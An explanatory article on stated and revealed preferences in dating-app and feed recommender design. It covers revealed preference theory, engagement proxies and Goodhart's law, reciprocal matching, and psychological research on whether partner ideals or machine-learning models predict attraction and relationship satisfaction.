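# Stated and revealed preferences in algorithmic matchmaking and recommender design

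## What are stated and revealed preferences, and how do matching and recommender systems use them?

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a questionnaire, rating, filter setting or conversation. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want, assuming that people choose what they prefer. The distinction comes from economics, and it matters to anyone who builds a dating service or social media feed because the software has to estimate what people want before it can offer them anything useful. Preference elicitation covers any method of making this estimate, from a sign-up form to a record of clicks.

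Stated and revealed preferences can disagree, and both can fail to identify someone a person would be happy with. Suppose Joan, a 34-year-old dating app user, asks on the sign-up form for a man of about her own age who has a university degree and likes the outdoors. These are her stated preferences. In her first month, she swipes right (signalling interest) mostly on men in their twenties whose photographs show them in bars, and the app records these swipes as her revealed preferences. A year later, she is living contentedly with a divorced electrician of 46 who has no degree and hates camping. Neither set of preferences would have led a system to suggest him. She might have been just as content with a graduate who liked hill-walking if one had returned her interest, so the example doesn't establish that the electrician was what she wanted all along.

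### What choices reveal about preferences

In the ordinary sense, a preference is a person's comparison of two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* calls it a subjective comparative evaluation, which makes it a state of mind. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed deriving the theory of consumer demand from observable choices alone, without referring to states of mind, because economists had no accepted way to measure utility, the satisfaction people get from goods.

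The weak axiom of revealed preference is central to the approach. Under this axiom, a person who picks X from a set of options that also contains Y never picks Y without also picking X from another set that contains both. Formally, let C(A) be the options she chooses from a set A. If X and Y are both in A, and X is in C(A), then for every set B that contains X, if Y is in C(B), X is also in C(B).

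An observer can then start to rank the options, placing X at least as high as Y if the person ever chose X when Y was available. In 1950, Houthakker added the restrictions on choice that Samuelson's version of revealed preference theory lacked, and in 1967, Afriat showed how to construct a utility function, which gives each option a numerical score, from a finite set of choices (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). Economists now use such functions to forecast choices they have not observed. A video service does something similar when it uses the videos a person has watched to predict which others she would choose.

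Inferring preferences from choices requires that the chooser choose consistently from one menu to the next, keep her preferences steady between observations, and know what she is choosing. Politeness can make choices inconsistent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest called Erna declines the last apple in the fruit basket, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her taste for apples is the same in both cases. Beck gives an example of a mistaken choice, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. Inferring that Sam likes wasabi would lead to poor predictions of what Sam will choose to eat next.

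To infer preferences from choices, an observer has to know what the options were. Joan's swipes are direct evidence only about the men the app showed her. An advantage of asking people is that they can state preferences about options they have never been offered. But answering is also a form of behaviour, and a wish for privacy or status can shape what people say.

Some economists make the stronger claim that a preference is just a pattern in choices. Hausman (2012) quotes Gul and Pesendorfer, for whom "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms in the standard approach. If they are right, Joan cannot swipe against her preferences, and the question of which signal to trust hardly arises. Hausman and Beck both reject the claim. Beck argues from the wasabi case that if preferences were choices, an observer would not also need to know the chooser's beliefs. Beck also argues that economists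 cite preferences to explain choices, and a choice cannot explain itself. Defenders reply that choices are most of the data economists have, and that equating the two removes a step at which inference can go wrong. Beck answers that a safer inference is little use if the predictions then fail, which seems right for a recommender, since its purpose is to predict.

Software needs only a weaker form of the revealed-preference assumption, that people's choices are good evidence of what they prefer. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) find this assumption throughout platforms' models of their users and think it is a mistaken foundation.

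### Reflective preference and wellbeing

A reflective preference is what a person would endorse on informed consideration. The philosopher Richard Arneson described it as what one would prefer after "thoroughgoing deliberation" with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Survey answers and clicks may not match it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) notes in its review of work on feeds that designers often treat survey answers as a stand-in for reflective preferences. This is an assumption, and it is shakier when people answer in a hurry or while distracted. Reflective preferences are hard to aim at directly because there is no easy way to work out what they are.

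Wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for them, is a separate concept from preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three accounts of it, based on material conditions, the satisfaction of wishes, or mental states such as happiness. Only the account based on wishes refers to preferences in the ordinary sense, and its supporters usually filter or refine the wishes, because people want some things out of ignorance and some wishes are self-defeating.

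The economist Amartya Sen also pointed out that people choose out of commitment as well as for their own benefit. Suppose Joan will only date within her religion. She says so, swipes accordingly, and would stand by it after any amount of reflection. Her stated, revealed and reflective preferences all agree, but she may still end up less happy than she would have been with someone else. Her contentment a year into a relationship is therefore evidence about her wellbeing, and only indirectly about what she preferred.

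### How a recommender produces a list

A recommender system is software that predicts how a person will respond to many items and chooses which to show and in what order. A common design does this in three steps.

1. **Gather candidates.** YouTube holds billions of videos, far too many for a slow and careful model to assess one by one. Google describes a fast first pass that cuts them to hundreds or thousands. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* gives a figure of about 1,000 for the equivalent step. On a dating app the user's own filters do part of this work. If Joan sets an upper age limit of 40, the electrician never enters the pool, and nothing later in the process can bring him back.
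2. **Predict responses.** For each remaining candidate, a more precise model estimates how likely this particular person is to click, reply, or watch to the end.
3. **Rank by a score.** The system combines the predictions into one number per item and sorts by it. Afterwards it may adjust the order, for instance to remove items that the user has explicitly disliked or to add variety.

The social network X offers a simple case of the scoring step. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, the company released the code for its For You feed in January 2026. The final score there, as X describes it, is a weighted combination of predicted engagements, where engagement means recorded activity such as likes and replies. In outline:

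score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will respond to this post in a particular way, and each w is the weight given to that response. Records of past behaviour can be used to train the predictions, but they don't determine how many likes should count as much as one reply. Someone has to choose the weights directly, or choose another outcome and fit the weights to it.

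Click records are flawed too, because people tend to click on whatever is near the top of a list. A click therefore reflects an item's position as well as how much the person likes it. Google's *Scoring* suggests correcting for this by scoring every candidate as if it were first on the list.

### When the items also choose

Unlike a video service, a dating service recommends people to each other, and a recommendation succeeds only if both accept, which makes the service a reciprocal recommender. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) models matching with two estimated preference probabilities for each pair, one for each direction, since Joan may like a man far more than he likes her. It adds an examination probability e(k), the chance that a user looks at the candidate in position k. This probability never rises as k grows,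 and is often set to 1/k down to some cut-off. The chance that Joan sends a like is her preference probability multiplied by the chance that she looks. A match requires a like from each side, so the system multiplies the two chances of a like to get the probability of a match.

In a made-up example, one man appeals to Joan with probability 0.8, but she appeals to him with probability only 0.05. A second man and Joan appeal to each other with probability 0.4. If the two people in a pair are at the top of each other's lists, the chance of a match is 0.04 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second. A system that considered only Joan's preferences, as a video recommender considers only the viewer's, would show her the first man, and a reciprocal system would show her the second. If the second man is instead tenth on Joan's list, with e(k) = 1/k, the chance of a match falls to 0.016, and if Joan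 sends no like, the most likely reason is that she never saw him. A system that logs only the missing like would treat it as lack of interest.

Unlike a film, a person can also give attention to only so many people, so a service that sends everyone to its most popular members wastes most of its recommendations. Tomita and Yokoyama treat this as a problem of dividing up limited chances to be seen. They found that a method built to maximise expected matches spread those chances very unequally. Their alternative maximises the product of users' expected matches, which heavily penalises any outcome that leaves someone with almost none. In experiments that included data from a Japanese dating platform, this method produced modestly fewer matches, but almost no user would have been better off with another's opportunities.

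What Joan sees therefore depends on other people's preferences and the service's definition of fairness as well as her own wishes. The calculation starts from preference probabilities that Tomita and Yokoyama assume an earlier method has supplied. If that method estimated them from swipes, the resulting allocation is efficient with respect to what people swipe on.

### What a system can observe

The system has to estimate those probabilities from signals that differ a good deal in how much effort they take from the user and how closely they reflect the user's goal. Joan's goal is a partner she is glad to be with, while someone reading a feed might want to spend her time well.

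| Signal | Cost to the user | Bearing on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Several minutes, and some candour | Can ask about the goal outright, but before the person has met anyone |
| Filter | Seconds to set, plus the loss of everyone it excludes | Concerns traits, never a particular person |
| Rating | A moment per item, which adds up | A considered judgment of one item, usually soon after seeing it |
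| Click or swipe | Almost no effort | A first reaction, often to a headline or photograph |
| Time spent | No extra effort, some privacy | Measures attention, whether or not the person enjoyed it |
| Later survey | An interruption that many people will ignore | Closest to the goal, but late and sparse |
| Return visit | No extra effort, some privacy | A judgment on the service as a whole, hard to trace to any one item |

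Kim and colleagues give the usual objections to asking users more questions: a platform cannot ask about every item, the questions tire people, and answers about a few posts are hard to extend to others. The signals that platforms can collect in bulk require no effort from users, but they are mostly less closely related to the goal than direct answers are.

Return visits may be a partial exception for feeds, since coming back tomorrow is more deliberate than reading one more post tonight. For dating apps, they are almost impossible to interpret, because people stop opening the app both when they find a partner and when they give up. A survey a year later could distinguish the two, but only if the user answers it and someone can still link the answer to a ranking from the year before.

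### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of its actual goal. For example, swipes can be a proxy for attraction, and session length for enjoyment. An imperfect proxy can still be useful, as long as it rises and falls with the goal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people make it a target. This happens because optimising the proxy changes the conditions under which it tracked the goal.

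Kleinberg and colleagues model a feed user as having an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and they count only the forward-looking side's satisfaction as her real utility. Without the impulsive side, she still wants more after each post with probability q, and otherwise she has had enough. Sessions then get longer only when q rises, so longer sessions mean happier users and the revealed-preference assumption is sound.

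With impulse back in the model, each post has a probability p of pulling the user straight on to the next one, regardless of her forward-looking preferences. After she has had enough, she will read another p/(1 − p) posts on average, which is one extra post when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.9. These extra posts take up her time and give her no benefit. A platform that sees only session length cannot distinguish a rise in q from a rise in p. If content that raises p is easier to find, a platform seeking longer sessions will find it, and session length will no longer be a guide to enjoyment.

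In this model, the platform's only goal is the user's happiness, so the failure doesn't depend on greed. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. They add that the same host would be right to refill the salad. For some content, more engagement does go with more welfare, and how much harm a proxy does depends on what the system changes to raise it.

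Dating apps face the same difficulty, with fewer items to recommend. If an app ranks men by the chance that Joan will swipe right, it will favour men whose photographs get a quick swipe. Her log then fills up with young men photographed in bars, partly because the app showed her those men. The estimate of her taste becomes more certain but no more accurate about whom she could live with.

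## Do people's stated preferences predict whom they are attracted to?

People's answers on a dating service's sign-up form are useful to the service only if they have predictive validity, meaning that they predict how people will feel about those they meet. Psychologists test this by asking people what they want in a partner and then checking whether they like people who fit that description. The answers predict attraction to some extent, but mostly because they describe what nearly everyone wants.

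### A speed-dating test

*Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (Eastwick and Finkel, 2008) reports a speed-dating study of 163 Northwestern University students. One to two weeks before the event, the students rated from 1 to 9 how important it was that an ideal partner be physically attractive, have good earning prospects, and be personable (fun, responsive, trustworthy and friendly). They also rated how much each of these would matter when they decided whom to see again. Each student then went on nine to 13 four-minute dates. After each date, they rated the other person on the same traits and recorded how much desire and chemistry they had felt. After the event, they said yes or no to meeting each person again.

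With this many dates per student, Eastwick and Finkel could estimate how strongly each trait drew each person. Suppose Joan and Ruth had taken part, and Joan's desire rose by 0.8 points for every extra point of attractiveness she saw in a date, while Ruth's rose by only 0.3. If people know what they want, Joan should have rated attractiveness as more important than Ruth did.

Eastwick and Finkel calculated 72 correlations of this kind, using three traits, four versions of the stated preference, three measures of liking and two scoring methods. Two were significantly positive and one was significantly negative. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant results. In one comparison, students who said beforehand that they would say yes to someone for being personable were not noticeably more swayed by that trait on the night (r = .05, where 0 means no relationship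 and 1 a perfect one).

Careless answering doesn't explain this. Students' ideals for a partner's earning prospects correlated at .53 with the ideals they gave a month later, and students who desired attractive dates more also tended to feel more chemistry with them (r = .62). So the students were fairly consistent in what they said and in what they responded to, but what they said was nearly unrelated to what they responded to. Eastwick and Finkel also found no sign that fear of rejection had made students hold back from people more desirable than they were.

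The study could still have missed a weak relationship. A dozen short dates give only a rough estimate of anyone's taste, and students at one university probably don't differ much in their earning prospects. In an earlier speed-dating study that Eastwick and Finkel cite, the correlations between stated preferences and yes-or-no decisions were weak, ranging from .00 to .17.

### Three measures of a match

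Later studies reached different conclusions, partly because researchers measured matching in different ways. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) found 35 published studies of people who had at least met their partners face to face. Few of the articles reported more than one measure, and researchers who relied on the weaker measures were more likely to conclude that matching matters.

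The level metric deals with one trait at a time. It shows whether the trait has a stronger effect on liking among people who say they care about it more, which is also what the 2008 study tested. In a regression, a formula fitted to predict one quantity from others, it is the coefficient b₃:

liking = b₀ + b₁ × ideal + b₂ × trait + b₃ × (ideal × trait)

Suppose b₂ is 0.3 and b₃ is 0.1 for sportiness, with everything measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Joan's wish for a sporty partner is one standard deviation above average, so each extra standard deviation of sportiness in a man adds 0.4 to her liking for him. Ruth's wish is one standard deviation below average, so the same increase in sportiness adds only 0.2 to her liking. If b₃ were zero, sportiness would add 0.3 for both women, and their stated preferences would not help predict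 how much it affects their liking.

Pattern metrics use many traits at once. The raw pattern metric is the correlation, across traits, between a person's ideals and the traits she sees in a partner. The example below uses a scale from 1 to 11. Its average ideals are close to the real averages in the worldwide test, and the other numbers are made up.

| | Loyal | Attractive | Sporty | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
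| Joan's ideal | 10 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Average ideal | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| The electrician | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Average partner | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The electrician's traits correlate with Joan's ideals at .61, but they correlate more strongly with the average ideals, at .93. He looks like a good match for Joan because he is loyal and not very religious, and most people want a partner who is more loyal than religious.

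The corrected pattern metric subtracts the averages before calculating the correlation, which removes the preferences nearly everyone shares. Joan's ideals become 0, −1, +2 and −2, and the electrician's traits become +1, 0, −2 and 0. The correlation is now −.66. Joan wants someone sportier than most people do, and he is less sporty than most partners, so he is a poor match for her particular tastes.

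Researchers calculate a score like this for every participant, using far more than four traits, and then test whether people with higher scores like their partners more. A raw score can predict liking even if matching has no effect, because people tend to like partners they see as loyal and kind, whatever they asked for. The straight-line distance between a person's ideals and a partner's traits, a natural choice for matching software, has the same flaw.

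### The worldwide test

Eastwick, Sparks and more than 90 collaborators tried to settle the question with a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews and accepts before the researchers collect data. They surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries and 22 languages. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner. They then rated their current partner, or the person they most wanted to be with if they were single, on the same traits. They also answered six questions about how they felt about that person.

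The results below are standardised coefficients (β). Each is the number of standard deviations by which liking rises when the match improves by one standard deviation.

| Measure of the match | Everyone | In a relationship | Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pattern, using the person's own ideals | .37 | .38 | .32 |
| Normative pattern, using the average ideals | .37 | .39 | .32 |
| Corrected pattern | .19 | .17 | .19 |
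| Corrected pattern, with the normative pattern in the same model | .11 | .09 | .13 |

For the normative pattern, Eastwick and colleagues replaced each participant's ideals with the average ideals of the whole sample, and the predictions were just as good as with the participant's own ideals. On this measure, a matchmaking service could have ignored a user's answers, used everyone's average instead, and predicted the user's feelings equally well. When the researchers put both patterns in one model, the normative pattern had a coefficient of .34 and the corrected pattern .11. Participants' individual tastes therefore added something, but about a third as much as the tastes they shared with everyone else.

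For single traits, the level metric averaged only .04, compared with an average effect of .27 for the traits themselves. A typical trait's effect on Joan's liking is about .31 if she cares about it one standard deviation more than average, and about .23 if she cares one standard deviation less. Eastwick and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need 4,475 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference. The 2008 study had several dates per person, which helps, but with 163 students it is not surprising that it didn't detect an effect of this size.

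Religion was the clearest exception, with a level metric of .13, probably because people disagree about religion far more than about most traits. Loyalty had an average rating of 10.1 out of 11, with a standard deviation of 1.5, whereas religiousness averaged 4.8, with a standard deviation of 3.3. If almost everyone asks for a loyal partner, a service learns very little about someone from that request.

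The results varied little between countries. An earlier study had found that matching mattered in Taiwan but hardly at all in the United States, and researchers had suggested that people match their ideals more closely where leaving a relationship is harder or family opinion counts for more. Eastwick and colleagues tested for such differences and found no consistent pattern.

A harder problem is that people may adjust their ideals to fit the partner they already have. To check this, the researchers followed a separate group of Americans for about three and a half months, including 189 people who gave their ideals while single and then began a relationship. The corrected pattern had a coefficient of .24 for these people, the same as for those who had been with their partner all along. They couldn't have adjusted their ideals to fit a relationship that hadn't started, although some may already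 have had the person in mind.

But the same follow-up included 687 people who stayed single and rated the person they most desired. The ideals they had stated earlier barely predicted how they felt about that person, with a coefficient of .01. The coefficient was .19 for singles in the main survey, who gave their ideals and rated the person in one sitting. These results are hard to reconcile, and they matter for a dating service because it collects people's answers well before any introduction.

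### What these sizes mean for one person's choice

A coefficient of .19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in how people feel about their partners. Suppose Joan has met two men, and one matches her particular tastes better than the other. If match scores and liking both follow bell curves, she would prefer the better match in about 56 of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 by chance. With a coefficient of .11, she would prefer him in 53 or 54. Ranking the men by how well they match the average person's ideals would correctly predict her preference in about 62.

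These figures are rough, because each participant in the main analysis rated one partner and Joan is choosing between two. The effects might be larger among strangers, since participants had already chosen or longed for the people they rated, which leaves less variation to explain. But participants also supplied the trait ratings themselves, and someone in love is likely to see her partner as kind, funny and clever, which would make the traits look like better predictors than they are. A dating service also has only a man's profile, not Joan's view of how kind he is once she knows him. The next section examines whether software can do better with profiles.

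Even perfect self-knowledge would not improve these predictions much. Participants in the worldwide test also rated three other people they knew, so the researchers could estimate how much weight each person gave to each trait in practice. Differences between people in these weights accounted for about 3% of the variation in romantic feelings on average, and less than 5% for every trait. If Joan could report exactly how much ambition matters to her, her answer could explain only that small part of the variation. People do misjudge their own preferences, for reasons a later section covers, but the predictions are also weak because people differ so little in how they weigh any one trait.

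### Attractiveness and earning potential

Men usually say they care more about looks than women do, and women say they care more about money than men do. Eastwick and colleagues compared these claims with what they call revealed preferences, meaning how strongly a trait is associated with liking. This measure uses reported feelings, not observed choices. The figures below are for heterosexual participants.

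| | Stated importance, men (1–11) | Stated importance, women (1–11) | Effect on liking, men (β) | Effect on liking, women (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 8.73 | 8.35 | .46 | .45 |
| Earning potential | 7.50 | 8.74 | .27 | .28 |

Men and women differed in the traits they said they preferred, especially earning potential, but hardly at all in the traits associated with liking someone. The researchers also ranked all 35 traits by stated importance and by effect on liking. Both sexes underrated attractiveness, men by about six places and women by about 13. Men underrated earning potential by about four places, while women overrated it by about four.

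The ranking of traits by stated preference mostly matched their ranking by how strongly they were linked to liking, with loyalty and supportiveness near the top of both. Being "a good lover" had the strongest link to liking but ranked only 12th among stated preferences. This gap may be only weak evidence that people misjudge their own preferences, since they probably rate someone as a good lover partly because they are already attracted to them.

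The speed-dating study had produced a similar result. A date's attractiveness correlated with romantic interest at .43 for men and .46 for women, and earning prospects correlated with it at .19 and .16. *Do Men and Women Exhibit Different Preferences for Mates*, a direct replication with 307 participants, also found that both traits increased interest and that neither effect differed by gender.

People seem to judge potential partners differently when reading a profile than when meeting in person. UT Austin's *Review of research calls into question sex differences in face-to-face mate preferences* (2013) describes a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that covered both speed-dating and existing couples. Eastwick, one of the researchers, said that attractiveness matters more to men than to women when they look at online dating profiles, but that the difference disappears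 once people have met. Eastwick and Finkel also cite a study of online dating in which men with higher incomes received more emails, while women's incomes made no difference.

If so, stated preferences may predict whom people contact better than whom they like in person. A dating app that checked its questionnaire against swipes could conclude that the questionnaire works, although both would measure reactions to a profile. But the evidence concerns men and women as groups and doesn't show that one user's answers predict that user's swipes.

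### A stranger's ideals and a broken age limit

In an experiment by Sparks and colleagues (2020), participants named the traits they wanted in a partner. To see whether these ideals were particular to each person, the researchers tested whether participants' own ideals predicted their attraction better than another participant's ideals did. Like the speed-dating researchers, they found little evidence of this.

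Age limits are a more practical test because dating apps enforce them strictly. *Women also prefer younger romantic partners* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study of about 4,500 blind dates arranged by Tawkify, an American matchmaking service. The 6,262 participants were mostly middle-aged, and each had given a maximum age for a partner. Matchmakers sometimes exceeded that limit when a person seemed suitable in other ways, so the researchers could see what happened when clients met someone older than they had said they would accept.

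After their dates, men and women were both slightly more attracted to younger partners, with a correlation of about .10 for each sex, although women had set a higher maximum age on average. Attraction declined gradually with a partner's age, with no detectable drop at the stated maximum. Eastwick, who also led this study, told Dolan that people's stated age preferences did not seem to affect their feelings "one bit".

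For Joan, this suggests that her upper limit of 40 was a bad reason to exclude a man of 46. His age might make her like him slightly less, but the effect would be about the same if her limit had been 50. The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because matchmakers chose when to break the limit. They broke it for people they thought promising, whose other qualities may have made up for their age, and they may have kept to it for the clients who felt most strongly about age. The study also covers only first dates, and age could matter more when people think about having children or growing old together.

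### The case for stated preferences

Some researchers think the speed-dating studies are misleading and that people do choose partners the way they say they do. Arizona State University's *Do men and women really look for different things* describes an experiment in which men cared more about attractiveness, and women more about social status, when choosing partners. The university said this was the first experimental evidence of the sex difference in real-life contexts and that it contradicted the speed-dating results.

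An advantage of experiments is that researchers can decide who attends. If women mainly want to avoid men with very poor prospects, an event for Northwestern students would not show it, because few such men would be there. The worldwide test included a much wider range of people, but it asked about partners they had already chosen or singled out, so they could have ruled out anyone they strongly wanted to avoid before the survey began. Whether men and women differ in the way they say they do is therefore less settled than the similar coefficients suggest.

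Evolutionary psychologists can also argue that these preferences evolved for choosing long-term mates, and that four minutes is too short for them to matter. Eastwick and Finkel can partly answer this, because for a month after the event their students also reported on 143 romantic interests from outside the study, whom they had known for over a year on average. The sexes still did not differ in how much attractiveness or earning prospects counted. Among students who wanted a serious relationship, the expected sex difference in the effect of attractiveness did not appear consistently either. However, the students were 19 and 20 years old, and few were choosing a husband or wife.

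Even if evolutionary psychologists are right that men and women differ on average in what attracts them, this does little to strengthen the case for a detailed questionnaire, because a service could account for that difference by knowing only a user's sex. To justify asking a woman how much status matters to her, the service would need evidence that women who say it matters more are more attracted to high-status partners than other women are.

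Studies of established couples provide more direct evidence. Around 2000, Fletcher and colleagues found that people whose partners matched their ideals reported better relationships and were less likely to break up. Some of the apparent benefit arises because the raw pattern metric is higher for partners with generally desirable traits. Happy people may also adjust their ideals, or their view of their partner, until the two match. But in the worldwide test, the pattern metric corrected for general desirability still predicted how much people in couples liked their partners, including people who had stated their ideals before the relationship began.

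Eastwick and colleagues also used education to check whether people were imagining the traits they wanted in a partner, since a partner's degree is harder to misperceive than their kindness. The level metric for education was .06 in the whole sample and .03 among couples and among singles. These effects are tiny, but about as large as those for the traits that participants judged for themselves, so wishful perception is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

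The evidence suggests that people's stated preferences carry some information about whom they are attracted to, so the claim that they have no idea what they want is too strong. But most of that information comes from preferences they share with everybody else. A dating service could use these shared preferences without a questionnaire, by assuming that Joan would like someone loyal, supportive and attractive. Her own answers are most likely to be worth collecting on subjects where people want different things, such as religion.

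Stated preferences can be worth respecting even when they don't predict attraction. If Joan says she will date only within her religion, the service learns which introductions she would accept, whomever she might be attracted to. An age limit could be the same kind of condition or a guess about whom she would like, and the service can't tell which from a filter setting.

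## Can an algorithm predict compatibility before two people meet?

Besides comparing one person's ideals with another's traits, dating software can search hundreds of questionnaire answers from both people for combinations that no psychologist has thought of. It can also learn from likes and messages. Researchers using these methods can predict to some extent who will be popular and who will like whose profile, but they have found almost no evidence that anyone can predict which two strangers will be especially drawn to each other when they meet.

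### Actor, partner and relationship variance

Psychologists divide the variation in attraction into three parts. Actor variance arises because some people are easier to please than others, and partner variance because some are more popular. Relationship variance is specific to the pair and is what remains after accounting for the other two.

Suppose three women, Joan, Ruth and Priya, each meet the same three men and rate their desire for each man from 1 to 9.

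| | Adam | Ben | Carl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Ruth | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Priya | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The average rating Joan gives is one point above the overall average of 5, so her actor effect is +1. The average rating Carl receives is two points below the overall average, so his partner effect is −2. From these effects alone, Joan should give Carl 5 + 1 − 2 = 4. She gives him 6, so the relationship effect is +2. Some of this could be chance, for instance if Joan was in a good mood when she met Carl. Researchers therefore ask several questions about each date to estimate how much of the variation is error.

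A matchmaker needs relationship effects because Adam can't date everyone. Suppose a service has to pair each woman with a different man. The best arrangement is Joan with Carl, Ruth with Adam and Priya with Ben, which totals 19 points, and the worst arrangements total 13. Without relationship effects, every arrangement would total 15, and the service could do just as well by pairing people at random. The same reasoning applies to the men's feelings about the women, which this example leaves out.

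In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) point out that a service could still help its users by excluding people who like hardly anyone or whom hardly anyone likes. But they argue that customers mainly pay for matches who suit them in particular.

### Predicting attraction at speed-dating events

Joel and colleagues tested whether software could predict each part of attraction in two groups of undergraduates who attended speed-dating events, 163 in 2005 and 187 in 2007. The first group appears to be the one in which Eastwick and Finkel found little connection between stated preferences and desire, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

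The students first spent half an hour on an online questionnaire about their personality, values, wellbeing, approach to relationships, own traits and ideal partner. The analysis used 182 measures from the first group and 112 from the second. A week or two later, each student went on about 12 four-minute dates. After each one, they rated how much they liked the other person, how sexually attracted they felt, and how likely they were to say yes to meeting again.

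Actor variance made up 12–14% of the variation in these ratings, partner variance 23–26%, and relationship variance 31–36%. The rest was error. Matchmakers need to predict relationship variance, which was the largest of the three components, so there was plenty to predict.

The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man is extraverted and whether the woman has low self-esteem. Each tree is built from a random selection of the data, so the researchers can test its predictions on the rest. If extraverted men appealed only to women with low self-esteem, for example, a random forest could detect this without a researcher specifying the combination in advance.

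The table below shows what percentage of each kind of variance the models explained. The ranges are there because Joel and colleagues tried stricter and looser rules for dropping unhelpful questions. For the last column, they built the models on the first group and tested them on the second.

| Part of attraction | First group | Second group | Correlation between predicted and actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
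| Actor | 15–18% | 5–10% | .19 |
| Partner | 20–22% | 18–27% | .26 |
| Relationship: men's desire for women | −5 to 0% | −3 to −1% | −.06 |
| Relationship: women's desire for men | −2 to 1% | −3% | .02 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly wider ranges of 4–18% for actor variance and 7–27% for partner variance. A negative percentage means the model's predictions were worse than guessing the average for every pair.

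The successful predictions required some self-knowledge from the students. Those who considered themselves attractive were more popular, and students had some idea of how choosy they would be. But a service that used only this information would send everyone to the same few people.

### Was the method to blame?

To check whether random forests could predict relationship variance at all, Joel and colleagues replaced the questionnaire with the students' impressions after each date. The models then explained 16–29% of the variance, and the best predictor was how much chemistry a student had felt. Chemistry is nearly the same thing as desire, so this check mainly shows that the relationship part of the ratings wasn't just noise.

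In a second check, the researchers created artificial data in which desire depended on combinations of one person's preferences and the other's traits. The random forests detected these combinations about as well as a regression that already included them. This is better evidence that the method works, although it could still miss effects much weaker than the planted ones.

The effects may be weak, since individual tastes explained only about 1% of the variation in liking beyond shared tastes in the worldwide test. The speed-dating models had only about 1,000 dates each to learn from. Joel and colleagues accept that attraction could depend on a great many combinations of traits, each with a tiny effect, and that finding them might require many thousands of participants.

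Even a weak prediction could help a service with many members, but only slightly. For women's desire in the second group, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from −.04 to .08. Suppose a service had a score with a correlation of .08, the top of that range, and used it to pick the best of 100 men for Joan. By a rough calculation, she would desire him about a quarter of a point more on the nine-point scale than she would a man chosen at random. That is far less than a customer would expect from a service that promises to find her a compatible partner.

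### Predicting satisfaction in existing couples

Some companies, including eHarmony, have claimed to predict long-term compatibility as well as initial attraction. The largest relevant study, *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020), covers couples who were already together. It combined 43 datasets on 11,196 couples, followed for 14 months on average, and again used random forests, this time to predict how satisfied each person was with the relationship.

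| Information used | Variation in satisfaction explained at the start |
|---|---|
| The person's own view of the relationship | 45% |
| The partner's view of the relationship | 15% |
| The person's own traits | 19% |
| The partner's traits | 5% |
| Both people's traits | 21% |
| Everything | 44% |

A person's earlier view of the relationship explained up to 18% of the variation in satisfaction at the end of the studies. Both people's traits, including age, personality, depression and general satisfaction with life, explained up to 12%. No model explained more than 5% of the change in satisfaction over time.

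The 45% figure is high compared with the speed-dating results, but a matchmaker couldn't use the information it is based on. The best predictors included how committed the partner seemed, how lucky the person felt to have them, and how satisfied the person was with their sex life, none of which exists before a relationship begins. People also answered these questions at the same time as they rated their satisfaction, so their happiness with the relationship may have influenced their answers.

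A service could collect both people's traits in advance, but most of the predictive power came from the person's own traits. People who are depressed or dissatisfied with life tend to be less satisfied with their partners. Knowing this about Joan might help a service predict how happy she will be, but it wouldn't help the service decide whom she should meet. Adding the partner's traits, which could inform that choice, raised the figure from 19% to 21%. Großmann, Hottung and Krohn-Grimberghe (2019), in *Machine learning meets partner matching*, reached a similar conclusion with 192 people four years after they had answered a personality questionnaire. Their model explained 37% of the variation in relationship quality, mostly from the person's own traits, and neither the partner's traits nor the similarity between partners improved its predictions.

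But these studies can't show that compatibility is unpredictable among strangers. The couples had already chosen each other and stayed together long enough for a researcher to recruit them, so the samples exclude most of the pairs a good matchmaker would want to avoid. Each person also rated only one partner, so the data can't distinguish someone who is happy with this partner in particular from someone who would be happy with almost anyone.

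Researchers could run a better test by questioning people before they met and following them into several relationships. In 2017, Joel and colleagues said they knew of no study that had measured even the standard predictors of satisfaction before a relationship began. The follow-up to the worldwide test has since done part of this, but it tracked people for only a few months and with one partner each.

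### How a reciprocal recommender learns from likes

Most of this research relies on questionnaires, but a dating app can also learn from its users' behaviour. *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a well-known method called RECON, which infers people's tastes from the messages they send. Suppose Joan has sent messages to 20 men, and 14 of them are non-smokers. RECON records this split, does the same for height, eye colour and other traits, and gives a higher score to men whose profiles fit the pattern. It also analyses each man's messages in this way to estimate how much he would like Joan.

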